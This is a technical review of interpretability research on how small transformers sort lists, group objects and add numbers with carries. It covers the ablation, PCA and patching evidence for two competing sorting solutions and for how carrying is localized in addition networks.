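Li and McClelland compared the embeddings of the six task tokens and found that those of the two sorting tasks were very similar. Copying resembled reversing and the two grouping tasks, all of which depend on the order of the labels. Grouping by shape was also similar to sorting by shape, and grouping by colour to sorting by colour. The network received the tasks as six unrelated symbols, so it must have learned these relations from what the tasks required. The similarities suggest that tasks share parts of the computation. The head ablations support this more directly, because the same heads contributed to several tasks.

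To examine how the network encodes objects, Li and McClelland took 200 of the longer lists, computed an average vector for each of the 25 combinations of shape and colour after each layer in each task, and then applied PCA. In the grouping tasks, the objects clustered after the first layer by the relevant feature, which was shape in one task and colour in the other. Neither layer consistently encoded the irrelevant feature. In the sorting tasks, the objects again clustered, this time by the first sorting feature, and within each cluster the values of the second feature lay on a ring. The second layer spread the objects along the second feature in the same way for every cluster.

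The clusters are consistent with the first layer recoding each object for the task. They could also explain why one second-layer head can handle several groups. If colour is laid out the same way within circles and within squares, a single comparison can pick the next colour in both. Clusters and rings were clearest in networks with most of their heads in the second layer. Li and McClelland suggest that more capacity in the second layer places fewer demands on the first layer's encoding and allows a more consistent solution across the grouping and sorting tasks.

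The plots support only part of this interpretation. They average over textures and labels, which hides the effects of both, although labels determine the order within groups in the grouping tasks. Li and McClelland ran a separate PCA for each layer and task, so the same axis may represent different directions in different plots. The rings may reflect a plain ordering from first to last rather than a circular code. When neighbouring values in an order have similar representations, as in the colour embeddings, PCA often bends them into an arc in two dimensions. Later layers also may not use a feature even if it produces a lot of variance.

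### What a layer gives priority to

In the journal version, Li and McClelland introduce a method that quantifies how strongly a layer's representations prioritise different aspects of an object, rather than relying only on inspecting plots. They report that information needed to guide attention takes priority over information needed only for the final output. Their description of the first layer's role is close to the recoding account. They say it tends to transform the input so that the second layer can share computation between repeated parts of one task or between related tasks.

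The task determines which information guides attention and which is only read out. When sorting by shape, the network needs the features to find the next object, and it reads out the label only because the output must include it. When grouping by shape, it needs the shape and the label, and it only reads out the colour and texture. When copying, the label alone determines where the network attends.

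The accuracies in the preprint follow the same division. The single-task sorting network was more accurate on items (99.6%) than on labels (98.4%), and the grouping network was more accurate on labels (99.3%) than on items (98.4%). In copying, accuracy was perfect on labels and 99.0% on items. The [1,4] network, which does all six tasks with one set of weights, showed the same pattern, with 99.7% for items and 98.4% for labels in sorting by shape, and 99.0% and 99.3% in grouping by shape. Item and label scores are not directly comparable, since the item score averages over three choices among five values and the label score is based on a single choice among fifty. But the scoring is the same in every task, so it cannot explain why items score higher in sorting and labels score higher in grouping.

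The label embeddings adapted similarly. Li and McClelland report in the journal version that the embeddings capture the order of the labels if the task requires it. Copying does, because the network must find the next higher label. Sorting by features mostly requires the network to distinguish each label from the other 49.

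## Two different solutions to sorting numbers

A one-layer network sorts Li and McClelland's objects poorly but can sort plain numbers, so a two-layer transformer trained on numbers could sort them using only one layer. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether such transformers use the second attention layer. Some did and some did not, although they differed only in their random initial weights. Both kinds sorted lists of the training length perfectly, but only those that used both layers could sort much longer lists.

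### The model and the removability test

The input is a list of $K$ different whole numbers between 1 and $N$, followed by a separator token. The network returns the numbers in ascending order, one at a time, and each output becomes the starting point for the next. After returning 17, for example, it must find the smallest number in the list that is greater than 17. It needs no other record of its progress, because no number occurs twice. Gatmiry and colleagues call the distance from the current number to the next one the gap.

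Each layer has one attention head and one MLP. The networks use no position encodings, so lists longer than those in training contain no unfamiliar position vectors. In preliminary experiments with position encodings, the networks learned more complicated algorithms in which tokens attended to themselves. Most networks trained on lists of 16 numbers, with 4,096 fresh lists at each of 60,000 steps, or about 246 million lists. They reached 100% accuracy early, and training continued until their loss was near zero. The order of the training data was the same for every seed.

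After training, Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer, kept the MLP that follows it, and measured the share of lists that the network still sorted without error, which they call the network's removability. For almost every seed, removability was close to either 1 or 0. Removing the first attention layer instead reduced accuracy to 0 in every network.

A removability of 1 means the network sorts just as well without the layer. A removability of 0 is harder to interpret, partly because the measure counts only perfectly sorted lists. A network that still got 75% of the numbers right without the layer would sort only about 1% of 16-number lists perfectly if its errors were independent. Removing the layer is also a zero ablation, so some of the damage could come from losing a constant in the layer's output. The low cluster therefore shows that these networks depend on the second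 attention layer, but it doesn't show what they use it for.

### One attention step or two

Networks with a removability near 1 have learned what Gatmiry and colleagues call a single-stage solution. Suppose the current number is 17 and the list also contains 23, 25 and 40. The first-layer head attends most to 23, but also gives some weight to nearby larger numbers. Its output is a weighted blend of their value vectors, which the two MLPs and the unembedding turn into a prediction. The network sometimes returns the right number even when the head attends most to a wrong one. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore hypothesize that the head selects a small set of candidates and the later parts choose among them, but they do not trace this choice through the MLPs.

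In a two-stage solution, the first head also attends to numbers just above 17. The first MLP processes that head's output, and the second head uses the result to attend to the list again, usually selecting 23. To test this, Gatmiry and colleagues gave the second head only the first MLP's output, without the embeddings or the first head's direct contribution. Accuracy fell by at most 0.05 percentage points in 13 two-stage networks. They had excluded two others, both trained with $N=1024$, in which the second head also used the rest of the residual stream.

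Two-stage networks differ in other ways. In the 17 tested, the first head's output was almost always unnecessary after the first MLP had processed it. The first MLP's output was also unnecessary at the final readout in 12 networks, but in the other five, removing it there left only 2% to 47% of the predictions unchanged.

*Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting* (Awasthi and Gupta, 2023) earlier described a similar mechanism in a two-layer sorting transformer. Awasthi and Gupta compared the transformer's internal vectors with the embedding and unembedding vectors of each number. After the first attention layer, the vector at the end-of-input token pointed towards the smallest number in the list. After the second, the vector at each output position pointed towards both the current number and its successor, and the last MLP suppressed the current number. They concluded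 that the network first finds the minimum and then repeatedly finds the successor.

They supported this reading by training networks to name the successor of a given number as a side task. The side task, together with some additional repeated numbers in the training lists, raised the share of perfectly sorted 100-number lists from almost none to 92.6%, although no training list had more than 20 numbers. Their projections show where the successor is visible, but not which layer computed it. The residual stream after the second attention layer still contains everything the first layer added, so a single-stage network could show a successor there too. Removing the second attention layer would distinguish a single-stage network from a two-stage one.

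### Why longer lists expose rare cases

Gatmiry and colleagues trace the difference on longer lists to numbers that lie close together. A short calculation shows how fast these become common. For any value $v$ below $N$, the chance that a random list contains both $v$ and $v+1$ is $\frac{K}{N}\cdot\frac{K-1}{N-1}$. There are $N-1$ such pairs of values, so the expected number of consecutive pairs in a list is

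$$(N-1)\cdot\frac{K(K-1)}{N(N-1)}=\frac{K(K-1)}{N}$$

The sorted list has $K-1$ pairs of neighbours. Each is equally likely to be consecutive, because swapping two gaps turns one possible list into another that is just as probable. Dividing by $K-1$ gives the chance that two neighbours in sorted order are consecutive integers:

$$P(\text{gap}=1)=\frac{K}{N}$$

By the same reasoning, the chance that a number with at least three larger ones in the list begins a run of four consecutive integers is $\frac{K(K-1)(K-2)}{N(N-1)(N-2)}$. The mean gap is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. For $N=256$ the values are:

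| Numbers in the list | Mean gap | Chance of a gap of 1 | Chance of a run of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6.25% | 0.02% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 12.5% | 0.18% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12.4% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

The average 16-number training list has about one gap of 1, but crowded stretches are rare. About one number in 4,900 starts a run of four consecutive numbers at the training length, compared with one in eight when the list has 128 numbers. Even a weakness limited to consecutive pairs would cause more failures on longer lists. A network that made an error on 1% of these pairs and nowhere else would correctly sort about 99% of 16-number lists, 53% of 128-number lists and 8% of lists containing all 256 numbers.

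Gatmiry and colleagues tested crowding without changing the list length by giving the networks lists with runs of consecutive integers. Two-stage networks trained on lists of 12 or more numbers made no errors inside runs of any length. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89% of the positions right on a list of 32 consecutive integers. Random sampling produces such a list with a probability of about $10^{-39}$, so none of the networks had seen one.

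Training on longer lists removed the weakness. At a training length of 64, where small gaps are common, single-stage networks also scored 100% on fully consecutive lists. But every network failed abruptly above some gap size, and this limit fell as the training length rose. Two-stage networks usually tolerated larger gaps than single-stage ones.

Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Execution Engines*, had already noticed that sorting transformers confuse close numbers such as 53 and 54. They also found that attention became blurred on lists longer than those in training. Gatmiry and colleagues connect the two observations, since longer lists contain more close numbers. But length can also blur attention by itself. If the right key's score exceeds that of each of $n$ competitors by a margin $m$, its attention weight is

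$$\frac{1}{1+n e^{-m}}$$

With a margin of 5, the weight is 0.91 against 15 competitors and 0.37 against 255. This fits a result from Awasthi and Gupta, who multiplied the scores by a learned factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. Without the side task, this raised accuracy on 100-number lists from 0% to 45.2%. Small gaps are therefore probably not the only reason sorting fails on long lists. The runs show that small gaps can also cause failure on their own, because single-stage networks failed on them at the training length.

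### How the two layers divide the work

Two-stage networks cope with crowded lists, and Gatmiry and colleagues attribute this to the first attention layer handling small gaps and the second handling larger ones. Part of the evidence is the ablation broken down by gap. Without the second attention layer, two-stage networks sort almost no complete list, but most still predict the next number with 100% accuracy when the gap is 1, though a minority fail even then. As the gap grows, the first head also attends less to the unsorted input and more to the separator and the numbers already returned, none of which can be the answer.

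However, which layer is needed depends on the current number as well as the gap. Without the second attention layer, accuracy at a gap of 1 was near chance for small numbers, rose steeply at around 150 and was almost perfect above 250. At a gap of 10 it levelled off at about 70%, and at a gap of 50 it stayed near zero for all numbers. The explanation based on gaps doesn't account for this dependence on the current number.

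Gatmiry and colleagues then forced the heads to attend to chosen numbers in 23 two-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers with $N=512$. One intervention redirected the first head, but only along the route that bypasses the second attention layer, so that layer kept its normal input. The other redirected the second head. An intervention succeeded if the network returned the chosen number. At a gap of 1, success rates varied widely between networks, and on about 20% of inputs either intervention worked by itself. Redirecting the first head worked much less often at a gap of 10 and almost never at 20, while redirecting the second head still succeeded nearly every time.

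These results settle the doubt about zero ablation, at least for larger gaps. Forcing attention replaces one number's information with another's without removing a constant, and the prediction changes to match the replacement. At a gap of 1, the ablation showed that many networks don't need the second attention layer, but forcing its attention can still change their answer. Gatmiry and colleagues compare this to a vote between two routes.

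At average gaps, the second head attends most to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, and the first head about 86%. At the training length, each head of a two-stage network has an average of about 1.5 keys that each receive more than 4% of its attention, compared with 3.6 for the first head of a single-stage network. At eight times the training length, the first head's count rises to 3.1 in the two-stage network and 8.7 in the single-stage network. The second head's count grows faster, to about 6 at 16 times the training length. The 4% threshold makes these counts harder to compare at long lengths, because no more than 24 keys can exceed it at once, and a head that spread its attention evenly over 100 keys would have a count of zero.

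### A possible hint from the first layer

Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the second head is much more accurate than the first because the first gives it an upper bound. Any number in the list above the current one is at least as large as the next number, so the first head can narrow the search even when it attends to the wrong number. Suppose the current number is 250 and the list also contains 262, 281 and 400. If the first head attends to 281, the second has to consider only the range from 250 to 281, where it finds 262. It therefore has to rank numbers reliably only within a short range, rather than across all $N$ values.

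To examine this, they treated the first head as if it attended to a single number. The second head's score then depends on four quantities:

$$s(z,x,t,y)=q(z,x)^\top k(t,y)$$

$z$ is the current number and $t$ is the candidate. The first head attends to $x$ from the position of $z$, and to $y$ from the position of $t$. The score changed greatly with $x$ but hardly changed with $y$, and it was high for candidates between $z$ and $x$. The first layer's result therefore enters through the query (Q-composition).

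Gatmiry and colleagues also varied $x$ while keeping the current number at 250, and averaged the results over 23 networks. The second head usually attended most to a number between 250 and $x$, and this number rose with $x$ until it levelled off at about 300. When they split the first head's attention among two to four numbers, the second head mostly followed the smallest, which is the useful one for sorting.

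These interventions show that the first head's target can steer the second head's search. It remains their hypothesis that this steering explains the higher accuracy and contributes to length generalization. The pattern also breaks down when $x$ is very close to $z$, as it would be in the longest lists, so the hint can help at most up to intermediate lengths. For longer lists, the explanation has to be the first layer's own ability to handle small gaps.

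### What tips training towards one solution

The initial weights are random numbers with a chosen standard deviation, or scale. Small differences in scale between the layers were enough to determine the outcome. The width of the network's vectors mattered too, as the following results for 16-number lists show:

| Setting | $N$ | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers at scale 0.01 | 128 | 26% |
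| Second layer raised to 0.013 | 128 | 100% |
| First layer raised to 0.012 | 128 | 0% |
| 32-dimensional vectors | 256 | 100% |
| 80-dimensional vectors | 256 | 0% |

The first three rows use 100 seeds each, and the last two use 70. Gatmiry and colleagues think that a layer with larger initial weights receives larger gradients and so develops structure first. If the first layer solves the task early, there is little pressure on the second attention layer to change. This fits their observation that in single-stage networks the second head almost never attends to the number that the network returns. When both scales were raised together, each solution appeared about half the time at very small scales, almost all networks were single-stage at very large scales, and the results in between followed no simple pattern.

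A larger range of numbers favoured the two-stage solution. Nearly all networks were single-stage at $N=64$, and most were two-stage at $N=512$. Together with the effect of width, this suggests that networks learn to use the second layer when one layer would distinguish neighbouring numbers poorly. When the width experiments were extended from 60,000 to 100,000 training steps, no network changed from one type to the other, though 16 of 775 stopped solving the task.

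Removability imperfectly predicts how well a network sorts longer lists. All two-stage networks trained on lists of 16 or more numbers sorted the longest lists almost perfectly, but those trained on shorter lists varied. Among those trained on 4-number lists, networks whose first head attended more to the input at a gap of 1 did better on 256-number lists (a correlation of 0.77). Some networks that Gatmiry and colleagues had steered by enlarging the second layer's initial weights also did worse than others. The worst of them appeared to rely too much on the second layer and showed less specialisation by gap.

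### Finding the minimum and counting out coins

The single-stage solution is sometimes better. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to return only the smallest of 16 numbers, this time with repeats allowed and $N=4096$. Some networks again used the second attention layer and others did not, but here the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

The two types had different weaknesses. Two-stage networks made errors when many numbers lay close to the minimum, and single-stage networks were worse at handling repeated numbers. Repeats are difficult because each copy takes a share of the attention. If the minimum has score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the next number has score $a_2$, the minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if

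$$a_1-a_2>\log n$$

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the second layer may help achieve this margin. But longer lists have more numbers near the minimum, where two-stage networks fail. Performance at new lengths therefore depends on whether a solution's weak cases become more frequent, which the number of layers doesn't determine.

A third task, greedy coin denomination, gave a more mixed result. The network receives a set of coin values and a target, repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits, and returns the remainders. With coins of 2, 5 and 9 and a target of 25, the answer is 16, 7, 2, 0. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to generalize better, in this case to larger sets of coins. But removability varied over a broad range instead of forming two tight clusters, and its relation to generalization was weaker. Dividing the coin networks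 into "single-stage" and "two-stage" would therefore be arbitrary, unlike the same division for sorting networks.

### More heads and more layers

The failure of single-stage sorting also depends on having only one head per layer. Networks with two heads per layer sorted long lists even when they didn't need the second attention layer, and one-layer networks with two heads did too. A second head in the first layer can apparently do what the second layer does in the original design.

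One possible reason comes from *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, where the two heads of a one-layer network often divided the range of numbers between them. Each head had to rank numbers only within its own parts of the range, so the scores of close neighbours could differ more. These parts became shorter when the training lists had smaller gaps between numbers. It is not known whether the two-head networks of Gatmiry and colleagues work this way.

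Removing spare heads also had different effects from removing spare layers. In 20 one-layer networks with two heads, removing either head destroyed most of the accuracy, although one head of that size would have sufficed. Removable heads became more common only with four or eight heads per layer. Whether a two-head sorter needs both heads also depends on the training data. On lists with small and fairly uniform gaps, the networks in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* developed one head that copied numbers and another that slightly adjusted its effect. Mean-ablating the adjusting head raised the loss a little and left accuracy unchanged.

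A network with four layers of one head each could depend on the first attention layer alone or on the first two, three or four. When all layers had the same initial scale, none of 50 seeds came to depend on the first layer alone. When Gatmiry and colleagues halved the initial scale of the later layers, 14 of the 50 did. These 14 failed on longer lists, while all networks that used at least two layers succeeded. The mechanism carried over less clearly, because the layers of the deeper networks did not specialise cleanly by gap and the candidate sets did not shrink from layer to layer.

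### How much one seed can establish

A diagram of attention in one sorting network could be correct for that network but wrong for one trained from another seed. In the setting where 26% of networks were two-stage, three independent runs would all be single-stage about 41% of the time, and it would take ten runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one two-stage network. Even many seeds only show what happens in the setting where they were run. All 70 networks with 80-dimensional vectors were single-stage, while all 70 with the same architecture but 32-dimensional vectors were two-stage.

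Averaging over seeds can also hide distinct groups of networks. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from hundreds of seeds on counting and addition. At many network sizes, accuracy on longer sequences fell into a high and a low cluster, so few networks were close to the mean. They still found the clusters when they replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss. Li and McClelland's widely varying [4,1] networks could be a mixture of this kind, though four seeds are too few to tell.

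Networks with different weights can use the same algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that small changes in hyperparameters and initialization led networks to add numbers on a circle in two different ways, by summing angles ("Clock") or averaging points ("Pizza"). *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes this because analysing whole groups of neurons together revealed the same disc-shaped representation in both kinds of network.

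*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) gives a clear example of networks that share a computation despite having different weights. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers to predict a random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each network had a three-dimensional subspace that was necessary and sufficient for its predictions. These subspaces pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but the activity within them was almost perfectly correlated between networks and followed the same dynamics.

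The two sorting solutions may also share some computation, since both begin with a first-layer search for numbers just above the current one. But they cannot be the same algorithm in different coordinates, because single-stage and two-stage networks produce different outputs for the same list of consecutive numbers, and a change of coordinates would leave the outputs unchanged. To establish how an architecture sorts, researchers therefore need to compare networks across seeds and settings, and to include inputs for which the candidate algorithms produce different outputs.

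## Adding numbers with carries

The mistakes an ablated network makes in addition can show which ability the ablation removed. If it removed only the ability to carry, the answer should be too low by exactly one in each column that receives a carry and correct in the others. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, used such mistakes to find out how two-layer transformers add three-digit numbers.

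He divides the familiar written method into four steps: add the digits in each column, check whether each sum reaches ten, work out which columns receive a carry, and add the carries. In 348 + 275, the column sums from left to right are 5, 11 and 13. The tens and units sums both reach ten, so the hundreds and tens columns each receive a carry, and the answer is 623. Without the carries, the last digits of the sums give 513.

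### The networks and the five classes of sums

Each digit is a token. For 348 + 275, the input is 3 4 8 + 2 7 5 = = =, and the network outputs the hundreds, tens and units digits of its answer at the three equals signs. The networks are encoder-only, so every position can attend to every other and all three answer digits appear in one pass. They have two layers, two heads per layer, 128-dimensional vectors and 128 neurons in each MLP. Kruthoff took all 500,500 pairs of numbers with a sum below 1,000 and trained networks from six random starting points on 30% of them. All six reached perfect accuracy, but one-layer networks did not.

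Because no sum exceeds 999, the hundreds column never produces a carry, and every problem falls into one of five classes:

| Class | Example | Answer without carries | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 123 + 456 = 579 | 579 | 33.2% |
| Carry from the tens only | 152 + 273 = 425 | 325 | 22.3% |
| Carry from the units only | 127 + 345 = 472 | 462 | 22.3% |
| Carries from both | 348 + 275 = 623 | 513 | 18.2% |
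| Carry through a nine | 348 + 255 = 603 | 593 | 4.0% |

The shares come from counting digit pairs. For a carry through a nine, 10 pairs of tens digits add up to nine, 45 pairs of units digits add up to ten or more, and 45 pairs of hundreds digits leave room for a carry, which makes 10 × 45 × 45 = 20,250 problems. A network that never passed a carry through a nine would still get 96% of all problems right, so this failure could easily go unnoticed in an overall score.

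### Adding in the first layer

In the first layer, each digit attends to the digit in the same column of the other number. In 348 + 275, for example, the 4 attends to the 7. The attention head copies information about the 7 to the position of the 4. The residual stream there still contains the 4, so it then holds the sum of the two digits' vectors. Digit pairs with the same numerical sum, such as 2 + 1 and 3 + 0, still give different vectors, which later parts of the network have to treat alike.

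On this account the heads only copy, and the adding depends on the skip connections, which carry each position's own vector past a component. When Kruthoff removed the information in the skip connections, average accuracy over the six runs dropped to 0.13, with a variation of 0.1. He scores each digit separately, so this is close to guessing. The test is imprecise because it deletes everything the stream contained at that point, but a network whose heads copied both digits might have stayed accurate.

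The second layer moves the column results to the equals signs. In the run he describes in most detail, one head gives each answer position information about the column to its right, which determines whether a carry is due, and the other head gives it information about its own column.

### Removing the decision head and the final MLP

In every run, one of the two second-layer heads, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, mattered more than the other. He zero-ablated this head and the second-layer MLP separately, and used a "corrected accuracy" to classify the errors.

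If an ablated network answers 348 + 275 with 513 instead of 623, its hundreds and tens digits are wrong. Plain accuracy gives 513 the same score as 983, which also gets those two digits wrong. Adding 1 to each of these digits turns 5 and 1 into the correct 6 and 2, but turns 9 and 8 into 0 and 9, which are still wrong. A high score after this correction therefore means that the network computed the column correctly but left out the carry. Where no carry is due, subtracting 1 instead detects carries that the network added by mistake. Random wrong digits would pass either correction only about one time in nine.

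The table gives the uncorrected accuracy, averaged over six runs. Bold marks the digits that should receive a carry.

| Class | No decision head: hundreds | No decision head: tens | No final MLP: hundreds | No final MLP: tens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| From the tens only | **1.0** | 0.49 | **0.14** | 0.99 |
| From the units only | 0.58 | **1.0** | 0.89 | **0.10** |
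| From both | **1.0** | **1.0** | **0.14** | **0.01** |
| Through a nine | **1.0** | **1.0** | **0.12** | **0.0** |

Accuracy on the units digit, which never receives a carry, stayed at 1.0 without the decision head and at 0.96 or above without the MLP. In every cell of the table, the plain and corrected accuracies add up to 1, so nearly all the errors are off by exactly one. For example, when there is a carry from the tens, removing the MLP leaves a plain accuracy of 0.14 in the hundreds and a corrected accuracy of 0.86.

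Without the final MLP, the network usually outputs 513 for 348 + 275 because it adds the columns but omits the carries. Without the decision head, it still outputs the correct answer, 623, but for 123 + 456 it may output 589, 679 or 689 instead of 579. So the network can carry without the head but needs it to avoid carrying where no carry is due.

Kruthoff puts the variation between runs at about 0.38 wherever the outcome was uncertain, so some networks must have added unwanted carries far more often than others. The scores near one half therefore do not mean that each network gets half of these digits right. The 0.14 could similarly be a small remainder in every run, or it could come from one network that carries into the hundreds by another route.

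Carrying uses only part of the final MLP. Kruthoff selected the neurons that were more active in at least one class with carries than in the class without, which gave about 86 of the 128 in one network. Zeroing only these produced a cleaner result than zeroing the whole MLP. Accuracy was 1 wherever no carry was due and 0 wherever one was, and adding 1 corrected every wrong digit. But 86 neurons are two thirds of the MLP, which is not a small specialised group. Zeroing 86 random neurons would show how much of the effect depends on the selection.

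### From column sums to answer digits

Kruthoff then ran PCA on the attention and MLP outputs in each layer for 20,000 random problems. Two problems from the table of classes illustrate what he found. The tens column of 348 + 275 adds up to 11 and receives a carry, while the tens column of 152 + 273 adds up to 12 and receives none, so the tens digit of the answer is 2 in both.

In the first layer, the leading direction separates column sums that reach ten from those that don't. After the first MLP, a second direction also separates columns that sum to nine. This is useful because such a column produces no carry by itself but passes on one it receives. After the second layer's attention, the leading direction at the tens and hundreds positions separates digits that should receive a carry from those that shouldn't. After the final MLP, the vectors are grouped by answer digit. One-layer networks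 also separated sums by whether they reach ten, but never by whether a carry was due.

In some runs the carry did not appear in the two leading directions, and Kruthoff found it in a later one. For example, one network arranged the tens digits on a pentagon, with 0 and 5 at one corner, 1 and 6 at the next, and so on. Problems with and without a carry differed by a rotation of one corner. The third direction explicitly separated them, and it also separated digits below 5 from the rest. Searching further directions until one fits makes a match more likely, so the plots alone are weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than the ablations.

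When Kruthoff ablated the decision head and repeated the PCA, the separation by carry disappeared. At the tens position, problems like 152 + 273 now overlapped with problems like 348 + 275, although only the second kind should receive a carry there. The ablated network made its mistakes on these problems. It got the tens digit right in only 49% of those with a carry from the tens only, like 152 + 273, and often gave the equivalent of 435 instead of 425. Ablating the other head changed details of the plots but did not remove the separation.

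Ablating the head thus both removes the encoded carry distinction and produces the errors expected from losing it. But ablation removes the head's entire output, which may include more than the carry. It would be more specific to shift a vector along the carry direction alone and check that the answer digit rises by one.

Kruthoff also measured how much the final MLP pulls together the vectors of problems with the same answer digit. The spread in their overlaps shrank to 0.42 of its former size at the hundreds, 0.13 at the tens and 0.28 at the units. The units never receive a carry, so this shrinkage is not specific to carrying. Even there, the MLP has to bring together sums such as 3 + 5 and 9 + 9, which both end in 8.

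### How modular is the algorithm?

Kruthoff concludes that each step of the algorithm has its own part of the network: the first layer adds and compares with ten, the second layer's attention determines where a carry is due, and the final MLP adds it. His experiments with other settings support the order of the steps better than the assignment of each step to one part. He notes that the decision head is typically not the only path for information about carries. In one run with less training data, the first layer's attention had already fetched the neighbouring column, and the second layer's attention did not separate problems by carry at all. Without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, zeroing the whole final MLP removed carrying alone in only one of the runs. With 1,024 neurons in the MLP, zeroing all of them reduced accuracy generally in most runs, and he had to select about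 650 neurons to remove only carrying.

Zero ablation also affects the interpretation of the decision head. The final MLP may happen to treat the zero vector as a carry. Mean ablation would insert a vector between the carry and no-carry groups, and the network might then omit carries as well as add unwanted ones. The head would probably still appear to supply information about carries, but the errors might no longer be one-sided.

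Changing the architecture gave broadly similar results. In three-layer networks, the first layer again compared the sums with ten, and removing the final MLP again removed most carries, with a corrected accuracy of about 0.8. The exception was problems such as 348 + 255, where the tens digit was still right 99% of the time without that MLP, so an earlier part of the network must add that carry. Removing any single head from the last two layers had no significant effect. Some runs showed the familiar pattern of unwanted carries, but only when Kruthoff removed all of the second layer's attention together with one head of the third.

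He also tested decoder-only networks, in which each position can attend only to earlier ones and the answer is produced one digit at a time. Again one head determined whether a carry was due, and about 92 neurons in the final MLP added it, although the separation in the PCA was less clear. The clearest ablation result came from a network for four-digit addition. With its final MLP zeroed, every digit that should have received a carry was wrong, and adding 1 corrected them all.

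### Longer numbers

Networks trained on three-digit sums did not learn a method that works for all lengths. Networks that had input positions for six digits but were trained only on three-digit sums reached 10–15% accuracy on six-digit sums. In one network, accuracy on these sums fell from 20% halfway through training to 2% at the end, as the attention patterns for the additional columns deteriorated. Kruthoff concedes in a footnote that, because of this, "algorithm" is strictly speaking too strong a word.

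Adding 100 six-digit sums to the 150,150 training problems, a technique called priming, raised accuracy on six-digit sums to 0.93. The attention patterns and the separation by carry then extended to six columns, but the final MLP's role changed. Removing it reduced accuracy on nearly everything except the carries in the three additional columns, so it mainly corrected digits that should not receive a carry. The primed network therefore has the same intermediate results as the original, but a different part performs the last step.

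Kruthoff also took the network from halfway through training and fine-tuned it on 500 six-digit sums. It then scored 0.94 on six digits and 0.97 on three. He suggests that the components were largely in place already, because the norm of the weights changed by only 0.2%. However, the norm measures only the overall size of the weights, so they can change considerably without changing the norm.

### Other small networks that add

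Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, had found that attention heads split up the work in a related way in a single-layer network. Their network adds five-digit numbers and produces the answer from left to right, with three heads that each read a different column. On problems without carries, mean-ablating the head that reads the current column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. This shows which head does the basic addition, but little about how the network carries. They propose, but did not test, that the MLP combines the three heads' results by lookup. The network failed when a carry had to pass through consecutive columns that each sum to nine, as in 445 + 555.

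Quirke, Neo and Barez address this failure in a follow-up study, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024, since revised). They trained 46 networks, mostly with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and changed 60% of the training data to include more of the difficult cases. Twenty-nine of the networks made fewer than ten errors in a million problems.

The intermediate result that they describe has three values. A column sum of 8 or less gives 0 (no carry), a sum of 10 or more gives 1 (carry), and a sum of 9 gives U, for uncertain. To resolve the uncertainty, the network combines a column's value $X$ with the value $Y$ of the columns to its right:

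$$\mathrm{TriAdd}(X,Y)=\begin{cases}Y & \text{if } X=U\\ X & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In 348 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, which gives U, and the units digits sum to 13, which gives 1. TriAdd combines these values and returns 1, so the hundreds receive a carry. PCA of individual attention heads showed three clusters, one for each possible value. This matches the first layer of Kruthoff's model, where digit sums of 9 form a separate group.

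All 27 accurate networks that could add performed the same subtasks in a permissible order, but they used different heads and had different amounts of redundancy. No single component was necessary in the networks that Quirke and colleagues examined closely. Kruthoff's decision head may therefore have had a large effect partly because its network was small, with only two heads per layer.

Their sufficiency test complements his ablations. In one five-digit network, they kept the 48 of 152 components that their analysis had identified and mean-ablated the rest. The network retained 94% of its normal accuracy, compared with 0% when they kept a random set of 48 components instead. With resample ablation, it retained only 62%. In networks that also subtract, the identified components were not enough, because the search had not found heads that matter only as a group.

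They also patched the carry directly. Exchanging activations between problems that differ in the deciding carry changed only the affected answer digit, while exchanges between problems with the same carry did not change it. Such matching is important. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of a small multiplication transformer, reports that patching a carry produced the intended digit in 85–95% of cases with matched examples, but in about 10% when the inserted vector was an average over unmatched ones. The unmatched average changed the column sum along with the carry.

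### Carries in large language models

Kruthoff looked for the same mechanism in three language models with 7 billion parameters each, Alpaca, Llemma and Zephyr. All three had many heads whose attention lined up digits of the same column. Removing one pair of these heads reduced accuracy on a set of four-digit additions from 33% to 17% in Alpaca, from 87% to 30% in Llemma and from 85% to about 34% in Zephyr. In Llemma, the MLP of a late layer also rearranged the vectors at one answer position according to whether a carry was due. Kruthoff calls this evidence suggestive. The ablations show that these heads matter for addition, but unlike the corrected accuracy in the small networks, they don't isolate the step that fails.

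Later studies of large models also find carries in the internal vectors, but they do not establish the same sequence of steps. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that the accuracy of probes for carries in three-digit addition begins to rise around layer 14 and is close to 100% by layer 19. Probes for the complete sum also approach 100% at layer 19, so the results do not clearly show that the model finishes the carries before the answer.

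Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, used patching to separate the columns. They identified groups of MLP neurons associated with the units, tens or hundreds of the answer. Inserting the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into the run on 347 + 231 = 578 should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, such interventions on the units changed the answer as intended 51% of the time. When they instead inserted the units activations from 347 + 415, where the units produce a carry, the model's probability shifted mostly towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, and much less towards 582, which has both.

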